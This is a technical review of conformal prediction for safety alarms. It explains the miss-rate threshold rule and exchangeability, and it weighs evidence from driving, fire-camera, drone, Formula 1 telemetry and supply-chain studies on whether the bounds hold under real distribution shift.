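# Testing conformal prediction's error guarantees on real driving and sensor data

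## How a conformal alarm threshold works and what it promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that limits how often a predictive model errs. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on. The user chooses an error rate, runs the finished model on held-out examples, and uses the results to compute a cut-off (or a set of plausible answers) whose average error rate is no higher than the chosen one. The limit holds for any model, including a bad one, and any data distribution, as long as new cases resemble the held-out ones in a precise sense called exchangeability, defined below.

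Conformal prediction can set the threshold for alarms, for instance in cars or fire cameras. The error that matters most there is missing a dangerous event. With a conformal threshold, no more than a chosen share of dangerous events will pass without a warning on average.

### Two errors and one score

Consider a system that warns a driver when another car is about to come too close. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use it as their running example. Software in the car takes the present positions of nearby vehicles, predicts where they will be shortly afterwards, and turns the prediction into a score. If the score crosses a threshold, the driver gets a warning. Later one can check what happened. The situation was dangerous if the true distance fell below a limit fixed in advance, and safe otherwise. (Strictly, Luo and colleagues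 define danger by the future that would have followed without a warning, since a good warning changes the outcome.)

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous events with no alarm beforehand. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe cases that get an alarm. A system that always warns has a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%, and a system that never warns has the reverse. The difficulty is therefore achieving a low miss rate without frequent false alarms.

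Here the model outputs a danger score, which is higher when the situation looks more dangerous. Luo and colleagues use a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, which is lower when the situation looks more dangerous. The argument is the same for either score.

### The calibration set and exchangeability

The threshold comes from a calibration set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. A model usually does better on its training examples than on new ones. If the calibration set reused training examples, the model would give their dangerous events higher danger scores than it gives to new ones, so the threshold would be too high and the system would miss too many new dangerous events.

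Exchangeability is the assumption that links the calibration set to future events. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. If the calibration events and the new event are exchangeable, the new one is no more likely to stand out than any of the others.

Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. When cards are dealt from a shuffled pack, every card is equally likely to turn up at every position, yet an ace on the first deal makes an ace on the second less likely. The textbook gives a smaller example with two variables, each 0 or 1, where (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the variables doesn't change these probabilities,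 so they are exchangeable, but they are dependent because they differ three times in four, while two independent fair coins would differ half the time.

The difference is useful in driving, where moments from the same drive resemble each other. Suppose the calibration set consists of short snippets, each from a different randomly chosen scene, and the system then processes several snippets from one new scene. The new snippets depend on each other, but Luo and colleagues point out that each one on its own is exchangeable with the calibration set, which is all the bound requires for that snippet. They also concede that exchangeability remains a strong assumption. A calibration set from one city in summer may not be exchangeable with a winter drive somewhere else.

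### The threshold rule

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, states the rule in its simplest form, for cameras that look for fire and smoke. Let α be the miss target, the highest miss rate that the user will accept. Take the danger scores of n dangerous calibration events and sort them from lowest to highest. Compute

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, and the system raises an alarm for every case that scores at or above it. If k = 0, every case raises an alarm.

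The threshold keeps the probability of a miss at or below α because the new dangerous event is exchangeable with the n calibration events. Together they have n + 1 scores. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The system misses the new event only if its score is below the k-th lowest calibration score. At most k − 1 calibration scores are then below the new one, so its rank among all n + 1 is between 1 and k. The probability of a miss is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at most α because k is at most α(n + 1). Ties cannot raise this probability, because an event that scores exactly at the threshold gets an alarm.

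The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, not their distribution or how good the model is, so the bound holds for every model.

With a miss target of 5% the arithmetic runs as follows.

- With n = 59, α(n + 1) is exactly 3, so k = 3 and the threshold is the third-lowest score. Two calibration events fall below it. The bound on a miss is 3/60, or 5%.
- With n = 19, k = 1. The threshold is the lowest score in the calibration set, so every calibration event would have raised an alarm. The bound is 1/20, again 5%.
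- With n = 18, α(n + 1) is 0.95 and k = 0. Even the lowest observed score would be too high a threshold, since it would allow a miss probability of 1/19, or about 5.3%. Every case raises an alarm.

When α(n + 1) is not a whole number, rounding makes the rule somewhat stricter than the user asked. With a 5% target and n = 58, k drops to 2 and the bound is 2/59, about 3.4%. A usable threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 dangerous events in the calibration set, or 99 for a target of 1% and 999 for a target of 0.1%. Luo and colleagues recommend about 50% more than this minimum, or roughly 30 events at 5%.

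If the threshold is tuned until the system misses 5% of the calibration events, without using the formula, the chance of missing a new event can be well above 5% when the sample is small. With 20 calibration events, one miss is allowed, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. By the ranking argument, a new event then scores below the threshold with probability 2/21, about 9.5%. The conformal rule uses the lowest score instead, which gives a miss probability of 1/21, about 4.8%.

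The conformal rule needs only 19 dangerous events because its guarantee is weaker than a conventional one. It bounds the chance of a miss averaged over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, but it does not certify the particular threshold computed from one of them. Certifying a fixed warning system takes far more data. Even if the system catches all of 30 recorded dangerous events, its miss rate may not be under 5%, because a system that truly misses 5% would catch all 30 about one time in five. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Luo and colleagues calculate that certifying a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes about 600 dangerous events, even if the system misses none of them.

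### Why calibrate on dangerous events alone

The rule above discards all the safe cases. Statisticians call this class-conditional or Mondrian calibration. The user divides the data into categories and runs the procedure separately in each. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) credits the idea to a 2003 paper by Vovk and others and says the name honors the painter Piet Mondrian. If the whole sequence is exchangeable, the dangerous events are also exchangeable among themselves, because shuffling them among the places they occupy is one way of shuffling the whole sequence.

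Because the threshold is calculated only from dangerous cases, the bound covers the miss rate but not the false alarm rate. Sandireddy describes the false alarm rate as whatever the detector delivers at that threshold. In the worst case, the danger score is random noise. The rule then places the threshold near the 5th percentile of the noise, and the system misses at most 5% of dangerous events on average. But safe cases draw their scores from the same noise, so about 95% of them also raise an alarm, which makes the alarm useless even though the bound holds.

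The procedure can also be reversed to limit false alarms instead of misses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes a version for detecting outliers in which the calibration set contains only clean cases. The threshold goes near the top of their scores, at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ (rounded up) counting from the lowest, and the system flags anything above it. On average, it flags at most a share α of clean cases. The miss rate has no such bound, because the share of true outliers flagged depends entirely on the score.

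To limit both missed events and false alarms, a designer can use the two-class construction in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), which sets one threshold from each class. The output for a new case is a prediction set, which contains every label that the calibration data do not exclude. Each class has its own guarantee that the set will contain the true label. If the model separates the classes well, the threshold from the dangerous events lies above the one from the safe cases, and any alarm threshold between them keeps both error rates within the target. If the classes overlap too much, the order reverses, and cases that score between the two thresholds get a set containing both "safe" and "dangerous". These sets still meet the guarantees, but an alarm must either sound or not sound, and either choice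 for those cases gives up one of the two error bounds.

Ordinary conformal prediction does not divide cases into categories. Its guarantee concerns coverage, the share of all cases, safe and dangerous together, in which the true outcome lies in the prediction set. When danger is rare, coverage can be high even if the system misses every dangerous case. Suppose that one case in a hundred is dangerous and a system labels every case "safe". Its coverage is 99%, above a 95% target, but its miss rate is 100%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same problem with groups of people, where prediction sets that always cover group A and never cover group B still have 90% coverage if group B makes up a tenth of the population. Readers of a safety argument therefore learn very little from good coverage over all cases. They need the coverage for dangerous events alone, which is one minus the miss rate.

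### When the error is a fraction

Unlike an alarm, which either sounds or does not, a pedestrian-detection camera can be partly right, for example by finding four of the five people in an image. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such partial errors by bounding the average loss, where loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on one case.

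Let the loss be the fraction of pedestrians in an image that the detector misses at a given confidence threshold. It lies between 0 and 1. The user picks the highest threshold for which

(n/(n + 1)) · (average calibration loss) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected fraction missed in a new image is then at most α. For a target of 10%, the average calibration loss can be at most about 9.1% with 99 calibration images and 9.91% with 1,000, so the correction soon becomes small.

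The term 1/(n + 1) assigns the unseen image the worst possible loss, as if the detector missed everyone in it, so the left side is at least as large as the true average loss over all n + 1 images. Imagine an observer who can also see the new image and picks the highest threshold at which that true average is at most α. By exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at the observer's threshold is the average, which is at most α. The real user assumes the worst-case loss for the new image, so their threshold is no higher than the observer's. A lower threshold never misses more pedestrians, so the user's expected loss is also at most α.

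For a yes-or-no alarm, the formula reduces to the earlier rule. If the alarm misses m of the n calibration events, the condition becomes (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With n = 59 and α = 5%, m can be at most 2, so the threshold is the third-lowest score, as before.

The proof assumes that the loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) restates the method's assumptions, including that the most cautious setting must always meet the target. An alarm satisfies this automatically, because sounding every time misses nothing, but an object detector may not. Sandireddy found fire and smoke images for which the detector proposed no box, even at a confidence of 0.001. The camera's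 alarm can still cover such images by sounding for everything, whereas a pedestrian for whom the detector proposes no box is missed at every threshold.

What a bound of this kind covers also depends on how results are averaged. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, apply the method to lung scans and give a small example. A detector finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another. It has found 83% of all the nodules (10 of 12), but its average per scan is 70%. Their bound applies to the average per scan, so each scan counts equally however many nodules it holds. For a road camera, a lone pedestrian on an empty street would count as much as a whole crowd at a crossing. That is probably what one wants, but it differs from a bound on the share of all pedestrians detected.

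The user must also choose which quantity to calibrate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that some conformal methods for object detection calibrate only the size of the boxes around objects already found. Those guarantees do not cover missed objects. The bound includes missed objects if the user calibrates the confidence threshold with a loss that counts them. Another option is to enlarge the boxes until they also cover the missed objects, but this fails on images in which the detector found nothing.

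### What the promise averages over

The miss bound holds on average over calibration sets and new cases, so the miss rate can exceed the target for a particular calibration set or type of case. Two teams that collect separate calibration sets from the same roads will get different thresholds with different long-run miss rates. The bound applies to the mean rate across all such calibration sets. An unlucky set can give a threshold whose miss rate stays above the target indefinitely, though the excess tends to shrink as n grows.

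The guarantee is an average over new cases, so errors can be concentrated in one kind of case. In Sandireddy's tests at a 5% target, the two detectors met the target across fire and smoke images combined, but they missed 8.2% and 8.6% of the images that showed smoke alone, and far fewer of those that showed both. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the detectors fell short on the images that matter most for an early warning. Errors can also cluster in time. Luo and colleagues observe that a driver who meets at most one imminent collision has little reason to care whether warning failures are clustered. A company with a large fleet does have reason to care, because the bound allows many vehicles to fail together as long as each failure is unlikely on its own.

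All of this follows from exchangeability, and the mathematics is not in dispute. Researchers disagree about whether recorded driving, camera and telemetry data (the measurements that a machine sends back as it runs) are close enough to exchangeable for the bound to be meaningful in practice. There are roughly three views. The first is that the bound holds on real driving data, with few enough false alarms to be useful. The second is that field data differ from the calibration data in ways that break the bound. The third is that the simple bound breaks but may be repairable, either with separate thresholds for separate conditions or with a threshold that adjusts over time.

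## The case that the miss bound holds on real driving data

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, have argued since 2021 that a designer can give a warning system a proven miss rate with only a few dozen recorded dangerous events, and that real driving data support this. They reason that dangerous events are rare and expensive to record, so a guarantee that requires hundreds of them is impractical for many systems. If conditions change, the designer can calibrate again, which they consider practical because the new set would also be small. They add that conventional guarantees assume fully independent data, which is rare in driving, so the realistic alternative to a conformal guarantee is often no guarantee.

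### From predicted positions to a warning

Luo and colleagues built their warning system on Trajectron++, a published neural network that forecasts where nearby road users will go. They measure danger by distance, but they weight the distance by direction, so that a car straight ahead counts as closer than one equally far to the side. Let x be the other car's distance along the direction of travel and y its distance across it, both in metres, and let v be the speed of one's own car in metres per second. The measure then amounts to

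d = √((x/v)² + (y/w)²),

where w is 1 metre, about half the width of a car. At 10 metres per second, a car 20 metres ahead and a car 2 metres to the side both have a weighted distance of 2. At twice the speed, the car ahead would have to be 40 metres away to count as equally far.

The same formula computes the safety score from the other cars' predicted positions and the label from their actual positions. A situation counted as unsafe if the result was below 25 in the main experiments on one dataset and below 3.5 on the other.

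Luo and colleagues prove that the probability of a miss under their version of the threshold rule is at most ε + 1/(n + 1), where ε is the error rate entered into the algorithm and n is the number of unsafe calibration examples. With 50 examples, the extra term is about two percentage points, so setting ε to 5% gives a proven bound of about 7%, and a designer who wants a proven bound of 5% must enter about 3%. Sandireddy's rule doesn't need the extra term because it rounds k down.

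### The experiments on nuScenes and Lyft

The nuScenes dataset has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore and split into 697 for training, 105 for validation and 150 for testing. The Lyft dataset has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Luo and colleagues used the validation scenes for calibration because Trajectron++ had been trained on the training scenes.

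Each scene contains many similar trajectories, so the researchers drew one at random from each scene to get examples they could treat as exchangeable. This gave 50 to 70 unsafe calibration examples on nuScenes, or about half to two-thirds of the 105 scenes, so "unsafe" there must have included much ordinary traffic. On Lyft, with its stricter limit, about 50 of some 2,400 examples were unsafe.

They ran 100 trials for each experiment. In each trial, they pooled and shuffled the data, split it again into calibration and test sets of the original sizes, and measured both error rates on the test set. On nuScenes, they varied the distance limit, the value of ε and the proportion of unsafe examples. The average miss rate stayed within the bound in every setting, and was generally within one or two percentage points of ε. The false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. Results on Lyft were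 similar. In an experiment with a robotic gripper, the miss rate also stayed within the bound, but there were more false alarms.

Because the data were shuffled, we would expect these miss rates from the proof alone. The proof doesn't cover false alarms, which depend on how well the forecasts separate safe situations from unsafe ones, so the low false alarm rate is the more informative result. It means that an off-the-shelf predictor, with a threshold computed from a few dozen unsafe examples, can catch nearly all the unsafe situations in these recordings without warning about everything. Luo and colleagues expect a predictor trained on a manufacturer's much larger data to do even better.

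### When danger becomes more or less common

Luo and colleagues conclude that the bound still holds when danger becomes more or less common, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe calibration examples. If one driving snippet in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample needs about 500,000 snippets to contain 50 dangerous ones. A team that looks specifically for dangerous events can stop at 50 and, under a condition discussed below, keep the same guarantee.

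To illustrate the point, Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples from the nuScenes calibration set, which raised the proportion of unsafe ones, and saw no qualitative change in performance. This outcome was almost certain, since the calculation never used the deleted examples. The mathematics establishes the result, so it doesn't depend on this experiment.

Calibration on all cases together does not keep its guarantee when the class shares change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, simulated three classes whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, while the cases within each class kept the same distribution. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its target coverage, both in this simulation and when they changed the class shares in a real dataset on wine quality. Weighting the calibration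 cases to reflect the new shares can correct this, but when those shares have to be estimated, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Separate calibration for each class keeps an exact guarantee whatever the new shares are, because the ranking argument needs exchangeability only within the class.

Angelopoulos and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their textbook, but warn that the prediction sets will be very large unless every class has many calibration cases. For an alarm, the equivalent is a threshold set so cautiously that the alarm sounds almost all the time.

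The miss bound depends on the mix of dangerous events staying the same. In Sandireddy's results on fire and smoke images, one detector with a 5% target missed 8.2% of the images with smoke alone, 4.6% of those with fire alone and 0.4% of those with both. Suppose that at a new site, 70% of the dangerous images show smoke alone, 15% show fire alone and 15% show both. The detector would then miss about 6.5% of the dangerous images, even though its miss rate for each kind hasn't changed. Similarly, a car calibrated mostly on merging traffic could exceed its target in a district where most dangerous events involve cyclists.

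Oversampling dangerous events is therefore safe only if it doesn't favour some kinds of dangerous event over others. This is hard to achieve. A team that searches its logs for hard braking will collect mainly events in which a driver noticed the danger, and a team that stages near-collisions on a test track will collect only the kinds it thought of.

Podkopaev and Ramdas consider it reasonable to assume that the mix of observations within each class stays constant when the class causes the observations, as a disease causes its symptoms. In driving, the observations cause the class, because the positions and speeds of road users produce the danger. If danger becomes more common, it is usually because the traffic, the weather or the roads have changed, and then the kinds of dangerous event have probably changed too. The robustness that Luo and colleagues describe is therefore most useful when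 a team decides how to sample its own recordings, and it gives much less protection when the car moves to a new city.

Unlabelled recordings from the new city cannot fully settle whether the old threshold still fits. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if the shift can take any form, no method without labels from the new setting can reliably find the right threshold for every class. Luo and colleagues would have the team collect about 50 new dangerous events. How practical that is depends on how rare the events are, and the obvious shortcuts for finding them distort the mix.

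### One driver and a whole fleet

Luo and colleagues think the bound serves an individual driver better than a fleet owner, because it allows failures to cluster. A conventional guarantee for independent data rules out such clustering because it treats the failures as separate tosses of one biased coin.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 dangerous events in a year and its system has a 5% chance of missing each one. If the failures are independent, the system will miss about 50 events, and a total outside the range from 36 to 64 would be unusual. At the other extreme, all the failures could have one common cause, so that the system misses all 1,000 events in one year out of twenty and none in the other nineteen. Both fleets satisfy the bound. A driver who meets just one of the events faces a 5% chance of a miss in either fleet, but the owner of the second fleet risks a catastrophic year.

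Luo and colleagues reply that the clustering comes from the data. If dangerous events resemble one another, failures to warn of them will too, whichever guarantee is used. They suggest that financial tools such as insurance could reduce the remaining risk. They also see little clustering in practice, because the miss rate varied little across random splits of the Lyft data.

The vehicles in a fleet also share a threshold, so their failures are correlated even if the events themselves are independent. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, note that the long-run coverage from a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution when the scores are independent and continuous. With 59 dangerous calibration events and a 5% target, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is about 6%. If it does, every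 car in the fleet has the same excessive miss rate.

The argument is also weaker for an individual driver than it seems, because it relies on treating the driver's one dangerous event as a random draw from all dangerous events. Someone who commutes through fog every winter is likely to have that event in fog. That driver needs to know the miss rate in fog, which the bound does not cover. Luo and colleagues recognize this problem and list as future work a guarantee that would hold whether or not it is raining.

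### Later studies

Later work supports parts of this case, though none of the studies below repeats the driving experiment. Sandireddy's study is the closest in method because it applies nearly the same rule to real camera images. It covers two detectors, three ways of turning a detector's output into one score per image, and miss targets of 10%, 5% and 1%. In all 18 combinations, the miss rate averaged over 200 random divisions of the data was at or just below the target. Single divisions varied by about one percentage point, so some ended slightly above the target. The usual practice of fixing a threshold in advance did much worse. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. To meet a 5% target, the two detectors typically needed thresholds of 0.28 and 0.42.

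*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) tests conformal bounds on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. The monitor receives small bird's-eye images, drawn from the recorded positions of the vehicles, and checks rules such as "the space ahead has stayed clear for the last 0.4 seconds". It estimates the margin by which the traffic meets a rule and subtracts a conformal correction. If the result is still positive, it certifies the moment as safe. Otherwise it reports that it is uncertain. Hoxha and colleagues computed the correction from one random moment in each of 1,066 calibration scenarios, to avoid counting neighbouring moments of one scenario as separate evidence. They then tested the monitor on 567 other scenarios, each 8.8 seconds long. The corrected margin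 was supposed to be no larger than the true margin in at least 90% of cases, and two versions of the monitor met this target for every rule.

This is good evidence that conformal calibration works as the theory predicts on scenarios drawn at random from one large driving dataset, but it is not evidence for the miss bound, because the 90% covers safe and unsafe moments together. The recorded traffic followed one of the rules 96% of the time. Of the moments that violated it, one version of the monitor certified 31.9% as safe and the other 10.4%. Since only 4% of moments were violations, even the higher figure is little more than 1% of all moments, well within the permitted 10%. The traffic never violated several other rules, so the monitor had no violations of them to miss.

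Hoxha and colleagues also tried a stricter calibration that uses the largest error in each scenario. The monitor then certified no violating moment as safe, but for the same rule, the share of all moments it could certify fell from 85% with the first version to 52%.

The warning system of Feldman and colleagues does have a miss bound, and it needs no formula for danger. A person watches recordings of a robot and stops each one when the robot's behaviour starts to look unsafe. The system stores the states at these stops as flagged states. It then scores each new state by its distance to the nearest flagged state minus its distance to the nearest safe one, and it warns when the score is low enough. It sets the threshold by scoring each flagged state against the others, so none has to be set aside for calibration, which is an advantage when there are only 25 or 30 of them.

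The bound covers the whole run, even though the system has many chances to err during it. If the system gives no warning during the run, then it also gave none at the moment when the person would have intervened, and the conformal threshold limits the probability of that. If a robot fails in a share β of its runs and the system misses at most a share ε of those failures, then at most εβ of all runs end in a failure without warning. This limit doubles if failures become twice as common, even though the limit on the miss rate is still ε.

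To test the method, Feldman and colleagues simulated 200 flights of a camera-guided drone through a gate, using a realistic 3D model made from photographs of a real room. They flagged 45 of the flights as unsafe. They then split the flights at random 20 times, each time building the system from 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights and testing it on the rest. The average miss rate stayed below the target for all four ways they tried of condensing the images. They also made 30 real flights, but used them to test a modified flight controller and did not measure the miss rate.

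The theorem counts a warning as successful even if it comes at the moment of danger, when it may be too late to act. In a follow-up, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) require the alert to come a quarter of a second earlier. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre on aircraft whose exact properties the pilot does not know, and calibrated their method on 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration grew too large. Over ten such calibration sets, each tested on 500 runs, their method's average miss rate was below the target.

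The drone study also shows a risk in acting on such a system's output. In another simulation, a drone that did not know where the obstacles were crashed in 52% of its flights. When Feldman and colleagues ordered it to stay out of the region that the system considered unsafe, it still crashed in 36%, because it flew along the edges of that region and met dangers that were rare in the calibration flights. When they instead left its behaviour alone until the system raised an alert, and then steered it toward a flight path that had been safe before, it crashed in 6%. Drivers may likewise change their habits once they have a warning system, and Luo and colleagues leave open how far that would alter the events that the system has to detect.

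## The case that field data break the bound

Critics accept the proof but doubt that it has much bearing on a system in use. A team calibrates on past recordings from the roads and conditions it had access to, but the system runs later and often somewhere else. The proof assumes that old and new events are exchangeable, which would mean that nobody could tell from the data alone which came first. Critics expect this assumption to be false for almost any machine that works outdoors for years, and when it is false, the proof no longer limits the miss rate. Other theorems limit the increase in the miss rate according to how much the new data differ from the old, but a team doesn't know that difference before deployment.

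Even a small difference between the calibration data and new data can raise the error rate above the bound. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and kept the same thresholds for several related collections. Coverage fell short of the 90% target on all of them. Other researchers had built one of these collections, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. With a 99% target, one network's coverage on ImageNetV2 was 97%, so its error rate was about three times the 1% target.

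Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to small calibration sets even when the data don't shift, because a hospital typically calibrates once and may keep an unlucky threshold. On images of colon tissue, with a 90% target, 19% of the calibration sets with ten examples gave coverage below 85%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the theory predicts about 20% (0.85¹⁰), but it weakens the claim of Luo and colleagues that a few dozen events are enough, at least for a team that calibrates only once.

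### A slip warning for Formula 1 cars

In *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring*, Kotla (2026) reports a failure on vehicle data. Traction control cuts a car's torque only after the tyres begin to lose grip, and Kotla wanted a warning before then. Public Formula 1 telemetry does not include grip, so Kotla used engine speed divided by road speed instead. In a fixed gear, this ratio is nearly constant while the tyres hold and rises when the driven wheels spin.

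For each driver, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) learned to predict the ratio from throttle, brake, gear and speed. The danger score was the size of the prediction error, and the threshold was the 95th percentile of the errors in the calibration data. A "static" detector flagged every sample whose error exceeded the threshold. Kotla's proposed detector, conformal volatility, raised a flag when the standard deviation of the errors over a rolling window of 20 samples exceeded the threshold.

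Kotla corrected two faults in an earlier draft. The draft left speed, the denominator of the ratio, out of the model's inputs, so ordinary acceleration out of a corner could look like an anomaly. It also used only each driver's fastest lap, which is unlikely to contain a loss of grip. The new version includes speed and uses every racing lap except those into and out of the pits. Kotla also checked the flags against timestamped records, whereas the draft only offered explanations after the fact.

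The data come from the 2023 Italian Grand Prix at Monza. Nineteen of the 20 drivers had enough samples in second to fourth gear, which the cars use when accelerating out of slow corners. Kotla used the earlier half of each driver's data for calibration and the later half for testing, which gave 55,563 test samples. The race-control records contained 14 incidents, all of them laps deleted for exceeding track limits, which is only a rough sign of lost grip. A flag counted as correct if an incident followed for the same driver within 12 seconds.

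The conformal-volatility detector flagged 15.3% of samples on average, and its precision (the share of flags that were correct) and recall (the share of incidents caught) were both essentially zero. The static detector flagged 23.4% and caught one incident, about seven seconds before it happened. Other window lengths and forest sizes gave similar results.

Flagging 23% of samples at random would probably have caught more incidents, at least three of the 14, provided the detectors had samples from the seconds before each one. They may not have, because they ran only on the second half of each driver's data and only in low gears, while the 14 incidents seem to come from the whole race. The scoring may therefore partly explain the near-zero recall.

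### Why the threshold was too low

The flag rate is more informative than the recall because it has an expected value in theory. If the second half of the race had resembled the first, the static detector would have flagged about 5% of the samples. It flagged 23.4%, and at least 19.4% for every driver. Kotla suggests correlation over time as a plausible cause. Successive telemetry samples resemble each other, and the errors were correlated for all 19 drivers on a standard test.

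Correlation alone probably cannot explain such a large gap. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, analysed series that are correlated but stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. If the dependence has practically vanished after τ samples, the coverage of a threshold computed from n calibration samples falls by at most about τ/n. Kotla had roughly 2,900 calibration samples per driver, so dependence lasting 100 samples would raise the flag rate from 5% to at most about 8.5%. For the rate to reach 23%, the dependence would have to last more than 500 samples, or several laps, and it would be hard to distinguish from a gradual change in the car.

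Kotla also notes that correlated errors produce runs of consecutive flags. In a stationary series, longer gaps between the runs offset them, so the expected rate hardly changes. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows how correlation widens the spread of measured coverage. A wider spread should put some drivers below 5% and others above. All 19 were far above, which points to a common bias, though drivers in the same race are not independent.

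Kotla's procedure is one source of bias. Kotla fitted each forest on the first half of the race and then measured its errors on the same samples, although conformal prediction requires calibration data that the model has not trained on. This can make a random forest's errors look much too small. Each tree normally trains on a random draw that contains about 63% of the samples, and a fully grown tree, the usual default, reproduces their values almost exactly. Only the other 37% of trees predict a given sample without having trained on it, so the forest's error on that sample is roughly 37% of what it would be on a new one, and the threshold shrinks in the same proportion. If the errors were normally distributed, a threshold meant to flag 5% of new samples would flag about 47%. The figure would be lower for a distribution with more extreme errors, so this fault alone could account for a rate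 of 23%.

Statisticians know that prediction intervals based on training errors can be too narrow. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, simulated a model with at least as many inputs as training examples. The model fitted its training data perfectly, so the intervals had zero width and never contained the true value. In their tests on real data, which included random forests, such intervals also contained the true value less often than intended in some settings. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) derives a worst-case bound for calibration sets that include some training examples, and concludes that the method tolerates a small number of them. In Kotla's study, every calibration example came from the training data.

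The race itself may also have changed. Cars get lighter as they burn fuel, their tyres wear and teams replace them, but the forest's inputs included none of this. Critics predict this kind of failure, but the design cannot separate it from the other two causes. Kotla could have isolated it by fitting the model on some first-half laps, setting the threshold on others and checking the flag rate on a third group. A rate near 5% in the third group and a higher one in the second half would point to a real change during the race.

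The study doesn't test the miss bound. The threshold came from a driver's ordinary samples, so at best it would have limited false alarms, as Angelopoulos and Bates's outlier detector does. The conformal-volatility detector lacks even that guarantee, because it compares the standard deviation of the errors with a percentile of the errors. The race also had too few incidents to calibrate a 5% miss bound, which requires at least 19 dangerous events, because only 14 incidents occurred in the whole race.

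### Supply chains during the pandemic

A study outside safety gives better evidence of what a real shift can do. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used supply-chain records to set up eight prediction tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, on records from before February 2020. Lee calibrated the models on half of the records from February to July 2020, checked coverage on the other half, and tested them on records from after July. The target coverage was 90%, and Lee averaged the results over 50 models per task.

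| What the model predicts | Weight of the top input | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 50.7% | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 28.9% | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 23.9% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
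| Delivery terms, per order | 23.7% | 95.5% | 87.0% |

Each calibration set had more than 35,000 records, so small samples cannot explain the losses. The passage of a few months cannot explain them either, because no task lost more than two percentage points when Lee repeated the exercise with models trained on 2018 data and tested on late 2019 data. The loss was therefore unusual, but the pandemic may not have caused it, since something else in the records may have changed in 2020. The calibration records already came from the first months of the pandemic, so using fresh data from early in the crisis did not prevent the losses later in it.

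The models' confidence also gave no sign of trouble. It rose after the shift in the three tasks that lost more than 70 points. A danger score that behaved like this would be lowest when the system was missing most events.

Standard statistical tests detected the same shift in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to the size of the loss. Lee therefore looked for a warning sign in the model, using SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the separate inputs. Lee averages the size of each input's contributions and treats a model as vulnerable if the largest average exceeds 40% of the total. Lee reasons that a model that depends mostly on one input fails when that input takes unfamiliar values. In the shipping conditions and sales group tasks, the main input was a document number, and only about 2% of its values occurred in both the training and the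 test period.

The share can be computed before deployment, and across the eight tasks, those with a higher share generally lost more (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match). Adding eight datasets from other fields brought the correlation to 0.85. But Lee chose the 40% limit from the supply-chain tasks, and only two of the eight other datasets lost more than 15 points. The rule flagged one of these, a forest-cover dataset that lost 82 points. It missed the other, a set of network-attack records in which the largest input had a share of only 21% and the loss ranged from nothing to 73.5 points, depending on the random seed used in training. The rule also wrongly flagged sales office, which lost almost nothing.

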